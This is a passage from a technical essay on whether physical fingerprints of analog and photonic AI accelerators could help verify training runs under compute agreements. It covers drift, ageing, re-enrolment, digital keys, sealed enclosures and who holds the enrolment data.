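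A photonic mesh might have a larger lead, since light crosses a one-centimetre chip in about a tenth of a nanosecond. But each training step also uses converters and digital electronics, which could easily take up most of the time. Any lead would also shrink as digital chips improved, because the enrolled analog chip would not get faster, so a twofold lead would not last long.

*Towards Electrical, Integrated Implementations of SIMPL Systems* (Rührmair, Chen and colleagues, 2009) proposed special memory circuits and analog arrays called cellular non-linear networks as possible hardware for SIMPL systems. An accelerator built this way would have to be hard to simulate and still accurate enough for training, and nobody seems to have demonstrated one.

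### Inspecting the chip

An inspector who visits the data centre can connect instruments directly to the chip, so a digital clone would not pass and the owner would need a physical copy. The inspector should also write new weights before measuring, because otherwise another crossbar could pass with weights adjusted to imitate the first. On a photonic mesh, the inspector would set the heater voltages instead.

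Rührmair and colleagues proposed a related use of bulk optical tokens, as "certifiable PUFs", which a user can check, within limits, for signs that someone has altered or replaced them. An AI accelerator is harder to certify because the inspector would also have to make sure that its control electronics pass the array's real signals to the instruments.

An inspector who visits can identify the chip in the rack that day, but not whether it produced last month's record. The inspector can, however, repeat randomly chosen segments of the record on that chip, so the tolerance would not have to cover differences between two chips. A match would not prove that this chip did the original work, since a good simulation could have produced the same record. But it would be evidence that the recorded data and settings lead from one snapshot to the next, which may matter more to the verifier than which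 chip did the computing. The inspector would use the fingerprint to confirm that the owner had not swapped the chip. Physical unclonability is enough for that, provided the chip has not changed too much since the original run.

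## Drift, ageing and rewriting

An inspector can recognise a chip only if it still gives roughly the responses that the verifier stored at enrolment. A large training run can take months, and a chip may stay in use for years. Three kinds of change can build up in that time:

- **Reversible change.** A different temperature, supply voltage or laser power alters the responses, which recover when the old conditions return.
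- **Slow irreversible change.** Stored conductances drift or fade, and transistors age.
- **Change from training's own writes.** Each weight update alters the component that holds the weight.

They affect the various sources of a fingerprint differently.

| Source of the fingerprint | Temperature, voltage, light | Time and use | Training's writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductances of memristors or phase-change cells | Shift | Drift or fade | Replace most of the pattern |
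| Vacancies that a reset cannot remove | Their effect on resistance shifts | Can move slowly, faster in heat | Leave part of the pattern |
| Transistor mismatch | Shifts | Changes as transistors age | Have no direct effect |
| Amplifier and converter offsets | Shift | Change as transistors age | Have no effect until someone recalibrates |
| Built-in phases of a photonic mesh | Shift with temperature | Measured only over days | Have no effect, since training changes only the heaters |

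### How many wrong bits the test can tolerate

In the earlier 256-bit example, the verifier accepts a chip if at most 40 bits are wrong. As the genuine chip changes, the false acceptance rate stays at about 10⁻³⁰, but the verifier rejects the genuine chip more often.

| Bit error rate | Average wrong bits | Genuine chip rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.8 | About 6 times in 100 billion |
| 10% | 25.6 | About once in 560 |
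| 15% | 38.4 | About once in 3 |

A verifier who expects 15% of the bits to differ can raise the threshold to 80 differing bits. The genuine chip then fails about twice in 100 billion attempts, and a wrong chip passes about once in a billion. Both figures assume that the bits are independent and that the verifier compares them directly.

### Temperature, voltage and light

Phase-change memory stores a weight in the size of an amorphous region, where the atoms are disordered and current flows poorly. Heat helps current through this region. The conductance follows the Arrhenius equation,

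G ∝ exp(−E_a / kT),

where E_a is the activation energy, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, measured an activation energy of 0.29 electronvolts for the amorphous material. They then built cells with a thin carbon layer that carries current past the amorphous region, and the average across 27 of these cells was close to the carbon's own 0.10 electronvolts. Warming from 25°C to 35°C would therefore raise the conductance by about 44% in the bare material and 13% in the new cells.

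Most of that rise is common to all cells, so comparing cells removes it, but the effect of differences in activation energy remains. If activation energy had a standard deviation of 0.01 electronvolts across cells (an invented figure), the same 10 degrees would leave a scatter of about 1.3% between them.

A design that compares each cell with a fixed threshold lacks this cancellation. Zhong and colleagues regard sensitivity to the environment as the main obstacle for such PUFs. Supply voltage can matter as much as heat, as it did in a design listed by Yavuz and colleagues, whose reliability fell as low as 68.3%. But with post-processing, the memristor PUF in *A Highly Reliable Dual-Mode RRAM PUF With Key Concealment Scheme* stayed reliable when the supply voltage varied by ±10%.

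Photonic circuits are sensitive to uneven heating. Silicon's refractive index rises by about 0.00018 per degree Celsius. If one 750-micrometre arm of a silicon interferometer is a degree warmer than the other, the phase shifts by about 0.55 radians, nearly as much as the largest built-in phase that Sarantoglou and colleagues measured. If both arms warm equally, the shifts cancel. A microring has no second arm to cancel the shift, so its resonance moves by roughly 0.07 nanometres per degree.

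Bin Tarik and colleagues read their photonic devices again after two days, at a temperature five degrees higher, and found a change equivalent to about 12% wrong bits. At that rate, a threshold of 40 wrong bits would reject the genuine chip about once in 30 attempts. The experiment does not separate the effect of temperature from that of time.

A change in laser power scales all outputs by the same factor, so comparisons between them stay the same unless the light becomes too weak for the detectors or strong enough to alter the silicon. Pavanello and colleagues plan to study whether an attacker could learn how their photonic PUF works by deliberately varying the laser power and watching the responses.

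### Drift in phase-change memory

After each write, the atoms in the amorphous region slowly settle into a more stable arrangement, and the conductance falls as a power of time:

G(t) = G(t_0) × (t / t_0)^(−ν).

Here t is the time since the write, t_0 is the time of the first reading, and ν is the drift exponent. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2019) reports an average exponent of about 0.06 on an IBM prototype chip. If the first reading is taken one minute after the write, a typical cell falls to 129,600^(−0.06), or 49%, of that reading after 90 days (129,600 minutes).

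Correcting all outputs by the same factor removes this average fall. Joshi and colleagues calculated the factor by dividing an array's total current by the total from the first reading. They tested the correction on an image classifier with 361,722 weights, each held by two cells. Without it, accuracy dropped from 93.75% to 10%, the level of guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. With it, accuracy stayed above 92.6% for a day.

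Rescaling cannot remove the differences in drift between cells. The model in *Accurate Emulation of Memristive Crossbar Arrays for In-Memory Computing* (2020) gives the drift exponent a standard deviation of 0.02. The table shows three cells that start at 20 microsiemens, one with the average exponent and the others one standard deviation above and below it.

| Drift exponent | After 90 days (µS) | After common rescaling (µS) |
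|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 12.5 | 25.3 |
| 0.06 | 9.9 | 20.0 |
| 0.08 | 7.8 | 15.8 |

The remaining scatter is about 24%. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022) likewise reports that multiplication errors on a complete chip grow over time despite rescaling, because each weight drifts at a slightly different rate.

How much this harms a fingerprint depends on how much the cells differed at the start. If their conductances vary by about 50% and each response bit comes from comparing two cells, the formula used earlier for read noise gives a bit error rate of about 14% after 90 days. A threshold of 40 would then reject the genuine chip about one time in five.

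The verifier can lower the bit error rate by waiting before enrolment. Drift depends on the ratio of the two times, which is only 90 between day 1 and day 90. Enrolling a day after the write therefore gives a scatter of about 9% at day 90 and a bit error rate of about 6%. Waiting helps only if nobody writes to the cells again, because each write starts a new drift.

Accurately programmed cells deviate much less from their targets, so drift can more easily hide those deviations. Joshi and colleagues programmed cells with a standard deviation of about 0.94 microsiemens around the target (the median across 11 levels). For a cell set to 10 microsiemens, 90 days of drift would add a scatter of about 2.4 microsiemens after rescaling. Comparing pairs of such cells, with the target values subtracted, would give about 38% wrong bits, far too many for the 256-bit test.

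The old and new deviations would still have a correlation of about 0.36, however, so measuring about 190 cells would be enough for a match five standard deviations above chance. A crossbar with 256 rows and columns has 65,536 cells. The verifier can therefore compensate for drift by measuring more cells, as long as the weights are not rewritten and the verifier knows them.

Newer phase-change cells drift much less. Syed and colleagues report a median exponent of 0.006 across 64 cells of their most compact design, which would mean a fall of 7% over the same 90 days. If the spread between cells shrank in proportion, the scatter would be about 2.4%. *Ultrafast Near‐Ideal Phase‐Change Memristive Physical Unclonable Functions Driven by Amorphous State Variations* (Go, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports reducing drift by adding 3% nitrogen to the material, which makes its atomic network more rigid.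 Engineers already want low drift for accurate computing, and it also helps fingerprinting, whereas the two goals conflict over precise programming.

Oxide memristors follow a different rule. *VeRA+* (2026) uses a model in which both the average shift and the spread between cells grow with the logarithm of time. The spread is

σ = 0.042 log(t) + 0.41 microsiemens,

with t in seconds. If the logarithm is the natural one, the spread reaches about 1.1 microsiemens after 90 days. In the earlier invented example, single pulses left a variation of 10 microsiemens, so this drift would turn about 3% of the bits. Write-and-check left a variation of only 0.58, and about 34% of the bits would be wrong.

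A cell's drift rate might itself serve as a fingerprint if each cell kept its own drift exponent across rewrites, but someone would have to measure whether it does.

### Tests over weeks and months

*A memristor fingerprinting and characterisation methodology for hardware security* (Aitchison, Halak and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on how a memristor fingerprint ages. The team tracked 32 titanium-oxide memristors on one die for a month. They swept the voltage across each memristor from −0.5 to +0.5 volts, too little to change its state, and divided its resistance at every positive voltage by its resistance at every negative one. These ratios describe the shape of the memristor's response, which changed less than the resistance itself. The team then matched each new set of ratios to the closest of the 32 original sets.

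After 6 days, 18 of the 32 cells matched their own first reading. After 30 days, 21 did, including 16 of the earlier 18. The other five had failed on day 6, which suggests that some failures came from temporary fluctuations rather than permanent loss.

Aitchison and colleagues also report a 100% success rate, but only after exclusions. They dropped the cells that behaved almost like ordinary resistors, which left 11 of the 18. Ten of these matched after 30 days. They also excluded the eleventh, which looked like an open circuit, perhaps because the probe made poor contact. Excluding a cell after it fails makes the success rate higher than a verifier should expect in practice.

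Even the raw figure could be enough to identify a chip. If another chip's cells matched only by chance, about one of the 32 would match, and the probability of 18 or more matching would be below 10⁻¹⁸. But the experiment covered a single die, so it tested whether cells, rather than chips, could be told apart. The researchers did not rewrite the cells between readings, and they left the effect of temperature to future work.

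Park and Kim tested their memristors for 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) at 100°C. Heat speeds up ageing by an amount that depends on the activation energy of the process. At 1 electronvolt, the test would correspond to about two weeks at 50°C, and at 1.5 electronvolts to about five months. The test checked that cells kept their high or low resistance, but a PUF bit depends on the last digit of a current reading, so it could flip well before a cell changed state.

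Go and colleagues report that their amorphous states should last ten years at about 89°C for the pure material and 101°C with nitrogen. These figures have the same limitation, because a cell can stay amorphous for ten years while its conductance drifts.

A longer test used carbon nanotube transistors, which store their state as trapped charge. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined nine of these transistors into a PUF with a 108-bit response in *Chip-scale reconfigurable carbon nanotube physical unclonable functions*. The transistors of one typical PUF worked stably for 120 days. The bit error rate was below 1%, but it was measured over repeated operation, not by comparing day 120 with day 1.

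| Experiment | What the researchers followed | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Park and Kim | High and low resistance states at 100°C | 2.8 hours |
| Joshi and colleagues | Weights and accuracy of a network | 1 day |
| Bin Tarik and colleagues | Responses of 56 photonic devices | About 2 days |
| Mahdian and colleagues | Spectra of photonic couplers | 11 days |
| Aitchison and colleagues | Signatures of 32 memristors | 30 days |
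| Liu and colleagues | Transistors of one nanotube PUF | 120 days |

Only the last of these is longer than a 90-day training run, and a five-year chip life is 15 times as long as that last one. The years not covered may matter less for drift than they seem to, because most of the decline under a power law happens early. At an exponent of 0.06, a cell that has fallen to about 49% after 90 days falls to about 41% after five years.

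Wear depends more on how people use the chip. Pavanello and colleagues name ageing as a weakness of electronic PUFs, including those based on the start-up pattern of SRAM. An SRAM cell that stores the same bit for a long time stresses one transistor more than its partner, which can eventually change the cell's usual start-up value. Zhong and colleagues describe a proposed circuit that flips all the bits in an array at once to prevent stored data from leaving such marks. Transistors in an analog accelerator's converters and controllers also wear unevenly.

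Reading can also wear memristors. Zhong and colleagues cite one simulated design that relies on memristors losing some of their state during reads, and another in which a network's accuracy declines with the number of operations, so that thieves cannot query it indefinitely. A training array performs very many reads, so a fingerprint may not last through a month of training even if it lasts that long in storage.

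### What training's writes do

Complete rewriting can remove a fingerprint or leave much of it in place, depending on the component. Chuang and colleagues' simulated memristors kept part of their old pattern. Go and colleagues measured a distance of 51.56% between the keys from different rewrites of their phase-change cells, which suggests that little of the old pattern remained. But their keys were short, and distances between separate sets of cells had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so a small number of rewrites could not rule out that some of the pattern persisted.

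In other devices, the original response can be restored. Gao and colleagues recovered their hidden memristor fingerprint with a single reset pulse. Liu and colleagues switched their nanotube PUF through several configurations and then reset it to its initial response. A verifier could use such a reset to inspect a chip after training, if the response survived the far larger number of writes that training involves.

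Training usually makes many small changes instead of erasing whole arrays. On phase-change cells, *Mixed-precision deep learning based on computational memory* (2020) found that the change from each programming pulse was partly random. Independent random errors accumulate with the square root of the number of pulses. Suppose the conductances at enrolment vary by 10 microsiemens and each pulse adds a random error of 0.5. For the pulse counts that Dupuis and colleagues simulated on phase-change devices, the results would be:

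| Training method | Pulses per cell | Accumulated random error (µS) | Wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Dupuis and colleagues | 6.4 | 1.3 | 4% |
| Standard backpropagation | 378 | 9.7 | 25% |

The genuine chip passes almost every time at 4%, but almost always fails at 25% with a threshold of 40. This is the favourable case because it counts only random errors. The verifier would also have to subtract the intended weight changes, and in-situ training leaves no separate record of them unless the controller keeps one.

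Writes also wear cells out. Park and Kim's memristors still had distinct high and low states after 50,000 switching cycles. Syed and colleagues report at least 1 million cycles for their phase-change cells, which they consider more than enough for running finished models, since these rarely need rewriting. A training run of 100,000 steps with a full switching cycle at each step would exceed what Park and Kim tested. Small update pulses should cause less wear, and so should rewriting cells less often, as Wu and colleagues' chip does. When cells fail, the chip gains stuck cells that it did not have at enrolment.

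### Remedies and their costs

Comparing neighbouring cells is the simplest way to correct for changes they share, but it halves the number of bits. The 32 by 32 array in *Halide perovskite memristors as flexible and reconfigurable physical unclonable functions* produces 512 bits from 1,024 cells. The comparison does not help when two neighbours drift at different rates.

The verifier can also choose the most stable cells at enrolment. Suppose 10% of pairwise comparisons give wrong bits. Most errors come from pairs with nearly equal values, so discarding the half with the smallest differences lowers the error rate to about 0.3%, but it also halves the length of the response. Discarding more pairs can make the response less distinctive. Pavanello and colleagues explain that very large differences often come from the design, so those pairs give the same bit on every chip. They recommend keeping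 pairs in the middle range, and plan to apply the same idea to the light levels in their photonic PUF.

Judging a cell's stability also takes time, because a cell that looks stable for an hour may still drift over a month. Aitchison and colleagues observed cells for six days, which was a fairly good filter for unstable ones.

**Reserved cells**, which training never writes to, avoid the problem of rewriting. The perovskite PUF works this way, with a pattern that its designers write only once, partly because their memristors tolerate few writes. On a chip with a million cells, 1,024 reserved ones would take up about 0.1% of the array. They would still drift and respond to heat. Like any separate fingerprint, they would identify the chip without showing that it did the training.

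A designer could narrow that gap by placing reserved columns of fixed cells inside the training array, so that training would no longer erase the pattern the verifier looks for. These columns would receive the same row voltages as the columns that hold weights, so every training input would also produce an output from the fixed cells. If the training record included those outputs, a residual test could check that the inputs had passed through this array. The test would not show that the neighbouring columns did the rest of the computing, and an owner who had measured the reserved columns could calculate their outputs.

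Temperature control keeps reversible changes small, but it requires extra power and hardware on a chip whose main attraction is saving energy. Pavanello and colleagues plan both a controller and an optical temperature sensor for their accelerator. The sensor would let the verifier account for temperature when judging a response. The reading has to be trustworthy, because an owner who can report any temperature can use it to excuse a mismatch.

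Error correction suits only small changes, because it reduces the key's secrecy. A chip that has aged or trained heavily usually needs direct comparison, with more bits and a higher threshold.

### Re-enrolment and stolen identities

When a chip has changed too much for these remedies to work, the verifier can measure it again and store the new responses. The old responses remain useful for checking records from the earlier period. For example, a verifier could measure a chip before and after each training run and compare both sets of responses with the record. If the two sets agree closely, the chip probably changed little in between.

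Re-enrolment can transfer one chip's identity to another. Suppose chip C was enrolled two years ago and now gives 110 wrong bits out of 256. The owner blames ageing and asks for a new enrolment. The device could be chip C, but it could also be a different chip, since two unrelated chips differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8. If an official accepts the owner's explanation and the device is a substitute, it will be registered under chip C's name and history, and the real chip C can be used for training elsewhere without anyone looking for it.

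The verifier should compare every new measurement with the original enrolment as well as the latest one, which limits how much the chip can change over its whole life. If re-enrolment only required the chip to pass the latest test, an owner who can adjust the responses, as with a programmable array, could gradually substitute another chip. At a threshold of 40 bits, the owner could set the substitute's responses 40 bits away from the stored ones, have them enrolled, and repeat. Four re-enrolments would cover the 128 bits between two unrelated chips. Reserved cells with permanently disabled write circuits would make this harder.

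Automatic renewal carries a similar risk. In the authentication protocol that Pavanello and colleagues propose, the verifier stores one response per device and replaces it after every successful session. The device sends its new response XORed with the current one, and authenticates the message with a key made from the current one. This saves storage and could keep up with slow changes in the chip. But an owner who extracted the current response could put another chip's response in the message and authenticate it correctly. The verifier would store that response and recognise the other chip from the next session on.

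Owners may also want a fingerprint to fail. They could heat the chip or rewrite its cells until it no longer matched an incriminating record, and then ask to enrol it again. Go and colleagues present reconfiguration as a security feature because it makes stolen keys useless, but they assume that a trustworthy party carries it out. In a dispute over training limits, neither the owner nor a rival government is obviously trustworthy. Both could attend each re-enrolment, measure the chip with their own instruments and sign the result. A chip that no longer matches any earlier enrolment should get a new identity, and the old one should stay on the list of chips that the owner must account for.

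## What an analog fingerprint adds to an ordinary digital key

The digital controller that runs an analog accelerator can hold an ordinary secret key, which does not drift or change during training. If the controller signs the training logs with this key, a verifier may not need the analog fingerprint. The fingerprint's clearest advantage is that it can reveal when someone has connected the controller to a different analog chip.

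### Where chip identity matters in Shavit's proposal

In Shavit's 2023 proposal, the firmware saves copies of a chip's weights at random moments and computes a hash of each copy. It either keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it with the chip's private key and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. Inspectors later collect the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask for the matching training records. In one example, where a developer owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, inspectors would have to inspect 771 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end.

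The inspectors then check the training record with a method based on proof-of-learning. Researchers have found ways to fake records that pass the original version. Forgery is even harder to prevent in Shavit's setting, because the owner knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the training cost. One suggested defence is to make the owner commit to the data and settings before training starts, when nobody knows which weights the firmware will save.

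An inspector first checks that the chip's serial number matches the one requested. A PUF could strengthen this check because it is harder to copy than a serial number. Ideally, chips would report their logs remotely, without an inspector's visit, but Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation. Most such attacks damage the chip, so inspectors should be able to find traces of them, especially if the packaging shows signs of tampering.

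Shavit also considers chips that cannot attest to their own firmware. The manufacturer could permanently attach such a chip to a host processor that can. An analog array and its controller would be such a pair, and the verifier would need to know that they are still attached.

These ideas were still proposals in 2026. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four proof of training, four on-chip mechanisms, and three re-running declared work. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have countries accept continuous on-site verification of how declared sites use their chips. These ideas may be tried earlier in export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists on-site inspection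 as an established method and short-notice requests to return randomly chosen chips as a new one.

Neither a key nor a fingerprint can help with a chip that the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. As dangerous training comes to need less hardware, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of an agreement do.

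Some verification schemes do not need to identify chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps that hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. The verifier later picks some hashes, and a separate secure facility re-runs the corresponding work to check whether the results match exactly. This suits digital chips, but an analog run cannot be repeated exactly, so a verifier of analog training has more reason to identify the chip that did the work.

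### How current AI processors prove their identity

Nvidia's recent AI chips show what a controller's key could do. Nvidia burns a private signing key into fuses on the chip at the factory. According to Nvidia, its Blackwell chips never expose this key to software, firmware or the host computer. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* explains that Nvidia's certificate authority certifies the matching public key.

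Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe what happens when a user starts a protected session:

1. The chip checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware and refuses to run anything unsigned.
2. The driver on the main processor and the firmware on the AI chip agree on a session key and encrypt the traffic between them.
3. The user requests attestation. The chip provides signed evidence of what it is, which firmware it runs and how someone has configured it.
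4. The user's programs can run only after this check succeeds.

Intel (2026) offers a service that attests to a main processor and an Nvidia AI chip together. Such features were far from universal in 2024, when only two of the ten accelerators that Clifford and colleagues compared, Nvidia's H100 and H200, had a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area that even the computer's operator should not be able to read or alter.

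Nvidia designed this system mainly to protect a customer's data from whoever operates the computer. It covers basic physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between chips, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". The attestation describes the chip and its firmware but not the computation that follows. For training records, the firmware would also have to log the run and sign the log, as in Shavit's proposal.

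A controller can also use an SRAM PUF to derive its key from the memory's start-up pattern, so the key exists only while the chip is on. Synopsys already sells this technology for authenticating chiplets, small pieces of silicon that manufacturers package together as one product.

### Five tests

| Test | Key in the digital controller | Analog fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the identity | Requires extracting a hidden secret | Easy to imitate in software; hard to copy physically |
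| Moving the controller to another analog chip | Goes unnoticed | Changes the responses |
| Proving that the analog part did the work | No | Partly, if nobody forged the outputs |
| Surviving years of use | Yes; an SRAM PUF needs error correction | Only with a wide tolerance or re-enrolment |
| Cost per chip | Low | Factory measurements and secret storage |

The owner of a linear crossbar can imitate it just by measuring it, which may take a quarter of a second. Copying a fused key is harder, because the owner has to break into the chip or infer the key from side effects such as the chip's power use. But a stolen key is a perfect copy that works in any computer, while an imitation of a crossbar fails as soon as an inspector connects instruments to the real array.

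An ordinary digital key identifies the controller, so the key's signatures remain valid even if the owner connects the controller to an unregistered analog chip.

Neither the controller's signature nor a residual test alone proves that the analog array did the computation. The controller signs whatever numbers reach it, and an owner who knows the array's deviations can fake a residual test. Using both makes forgery harder if the controller signs raw outputs as soon as it reads them, because a forger then has to feed it false signals during the run and can't just edit a file afterwards.

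A key stored in fuses can survive years of use because each fuse is either blown or intact, so small changes with age do not alter the key. An SRAM PUF does age, but its designer can avoid writing to the memory cells, whereas training repeatedly rewrites an analog array.

**Overhead per chip.** Where the controller already has security hardware, one more key adds almost no overhead. Even a new physical unclonable function (PUF) can be small. *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) simulated one in the layer that connects chiplets, and it added 0.23% to the area and 0.072% to the power. Analog fingerprints can reuse the computing array, so they may need no extra area, but someone has to measure every chip in detail. If a chip has 1,000 crossbars with 256 rows and columns each, and the verifier stores one byte per deviation, the file for one chip takes up about 66 megabytes, compared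 with less than a kilobyte for a public key.

The digital key is therefore harder to copy, more durable and cheaper, but the fingerprint is better at detecting a swapped analog part. Neither proves on its own that the analog part did the work.

### Detecting a swapped analog chip

The case for an analog fingerprint is strongest in photonic accelerators. Their control electronics usually sit on a separate chip from the one that carries the light, and a chip made only of waveguides, heaters and detectors has no digital circuit to hold a key. An owner could attach a registered controller to an unenrolled photonic chip, or move the registered photonic chip to an unmonitored controller.

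Pavanello and colleagues want the NEUROPULS accelerator to detect such swaps through its joint response, which depends on both chips and the connections between them. The control chip drives the modulator that puts the challenge onto the laser light, then converts the photodiode currents into bits. The signal lasts less than 100 nanoseconds, which makes it hard to intercept.

How well this works depends on how much each chip contributes to the response. In a simple model, each bit records the sign of a sum, with one part from the photonic chip and one from the electronics. If the part that stays in place accounts for a share ρ of the variation, swapping the other part changes a fraction

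(1/π) arccos(ρ)

of the bits. Suppose the electronics account for 10% of the variation. A new photonic chip changes about 47% of the bits, or 120 out of 256, so it clearly fails at a threshold of 40. A new control chip changes only about 14%, or 37 bits, and would pass about three times in four even without read noise. If both chips contribute equally, either swap changes a third of the bits, and the test catches both.

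This may be why the project does not rely on the joint response alone. In the design described in *NEUROPULS* (2023), an earlier overview, the control chip also has electronic PUFs to tie the two chips together. Pavanello and colleagues describe the joint response as a plan and report no measurements of it. The project is due to end on 31 December 2026, according to Open Access Government's *NEUROPULS Project*.

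Swapping the array is a smaller concern with memristors, because they can sit on the same die as the transistors that control them. If the designer also puts the controller and its key on that die, nobody can replace the array without replacing the key.

If the analog part is a separate chiplet with a digital connection, an ordinary electronic method may detect a swap as well as an analog fingerprint would. In *Know Time to Die*, Deric and Holcomb had one chiplet measure how long signals from its neighbour take to arrive. They tested dozens of programmable chips in Amazon's cloud, with 144 measuring cells on each. Repeated measurements of the same chip differed by 68.3 picoseconds on average and 124.0 at most. Measurements of different chips differed by 847.7 picoseconds on average and at least 686.0, so a threshold between 124 and 686 picoseconds told the chips apart without error.

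An attacker would have to tune a replacement chiplet to match these delays to within picoseconds, without seeing the enrolled measurements. Training does not change the wires, and the check does not need raw analog outputs. But the method requires a neighbouring chip that sends digital signals, and a purely photonic chip does not send them.

### A key inside a sealed enclosure

The best argument against needing an analog fingerprint is that a sealed enclosure could keep the controller and the analog chip together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting an AI chip and a small security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. If anyone tried to open it, the device would wipe its secrets, including the private key that signs its statements. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses.

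For an analog accelerator, the enclosure would contain the array, the controller and the connections between them. As long as the enclosure stayed intact, the owner couldn't move the controller to another array or feed it numbers from another machine, so a signature on the outputs would be good evidence that the enclosed array produced them. This evidence is stronger than a residual test, and it would remain valid even if drift or training had changed the array too much for its fingerprint to be recognized.

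Engineers have protected cryptographic processors in this way for decades, and a US standard, FIPS 140, sets out tests for the enclosures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that AI chips are larger and give off far more heat. If inspectors can visit, a simpler enclosure that only shows whether it has been opened may be enough, and it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism.

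Trust in the signatures then depends on the enclosure and on whoever built it. If the owner finds a way in without triggering the alarm, or the manufacturer leaves one, every signature becomes doubtful. Shavit raises the possibility of a chipmaker and a chip owner secretly cooperating. A fingerprint would give inspectors a second check that does not depend on the key. They could open a few devices and take measurements to check whether the enrolled analog chips were still inside. I expect this to be worth the effort mainly for photonic chips, and only if the fingerprint comes from parts that training does not rewrite.

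### Ten thousand chips

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 analog chips, each enrolled once at the factory, and the owner replaces 5% of them every year. The verifier checks every chip once an hour by sending a fresh challenge to cells that training never rewrites. The test rejects a genuine chip once in a million checks.

The verifier makes 10,000 × 8,760 = 87.6 million checks a year, so it should expect about 88 false alarms. Checking once a day would reduce this to about four. At an error rate of 10⁻⁸, which Sarantoglou and colleagues report for their photonic processor, even hourly checks would cause less than one false alarm a year.

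A second challenge resolves most of these alarms. A swapped chip almost always fails both challenges, but if read noise caused the first failure and the two results are independent, a genuine chip fails both with a probability of 10⁻¹², or about once in 11,000 years across the whole data centre.

Ageing is the harder problem, because an aged chip, like a substitute, keeps failing the fingerprint check. If ten chips in 10,000 drift past the threshold each year, they will look exactly like substitutes, and someone will have to inspect them before re-enrolling them. A controller with a fused key would avoid these false alarms, but it would also fail to detect a swapped analog chip.

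The owner also replaces 500 chips a year. After five years, that makes 2,500 retired chips, enough for a sizeable secret cluster if they still work. Inspectors would have to collect the retired chips or watch their destruction, and the factory would have to enrol 500 new ones each year.

The enrolment data for 10,000 chips is manageable. Hourly checks for five years require 43,800 challenges per chip. At 256 bits each, the responses take up 1.4 megabytes per chip, or 14 gigabytes in total. Residual tests instead need the full list of deviations, which takes up 66 megabytes per chip, or about 655 gigabytes in total. At a quarter of a second per crossbar, one test station would need about four weeks to measure all the chips.

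### Who holds the enrolment data

Anyone may see the public key that belongs to a fused private key, so governments could publish a list of all registered chips. The enrolment data for an analog fingerprint, however, must stay secret, because either side could use it for forgery. Its holder must therefore not leak or misuse it, and both sides must trust the holder to report the results of checks honestly.

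The manufacturer is the obvious candidate to hold the fingerprint data because it already tests every chip. But its government could demand a copy of the data or order it to register a substitute under a genuine chip's name, so a rival state would have little reason to trust the manufacturer. If the rival state held the data instead, the chip owner's government would worry that the rival might misuse it.

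Digital keys still require some trust in the chip manufacturer. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, lists this dependence as a serious limitation of attestation. A manufacturer that burns private keys into its chips could keep copies, or it could certify a key that belongs to no real chip. An SRAM PUF reduces the risk of copied keys, because the chip can derive its private key internally and release only the public one.

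A neutral body could hold the analog data. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) suggests independent verification authorities for chip production in general, because it finds that no single technique gives enough protection. Inspectors from both sides could watch the enrolment and keep a hash of each chip's file, so that they could detect any later change to the file.

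The two governments could also split the file. One would hold a random string as long as the file, and the other would hold the file XORed with that string. Neither share reveals anything alone, so neither government could forge a response without the other. For each check, they would have to combine the shares on equipment that both trust, and either could block the check by withholding its share.
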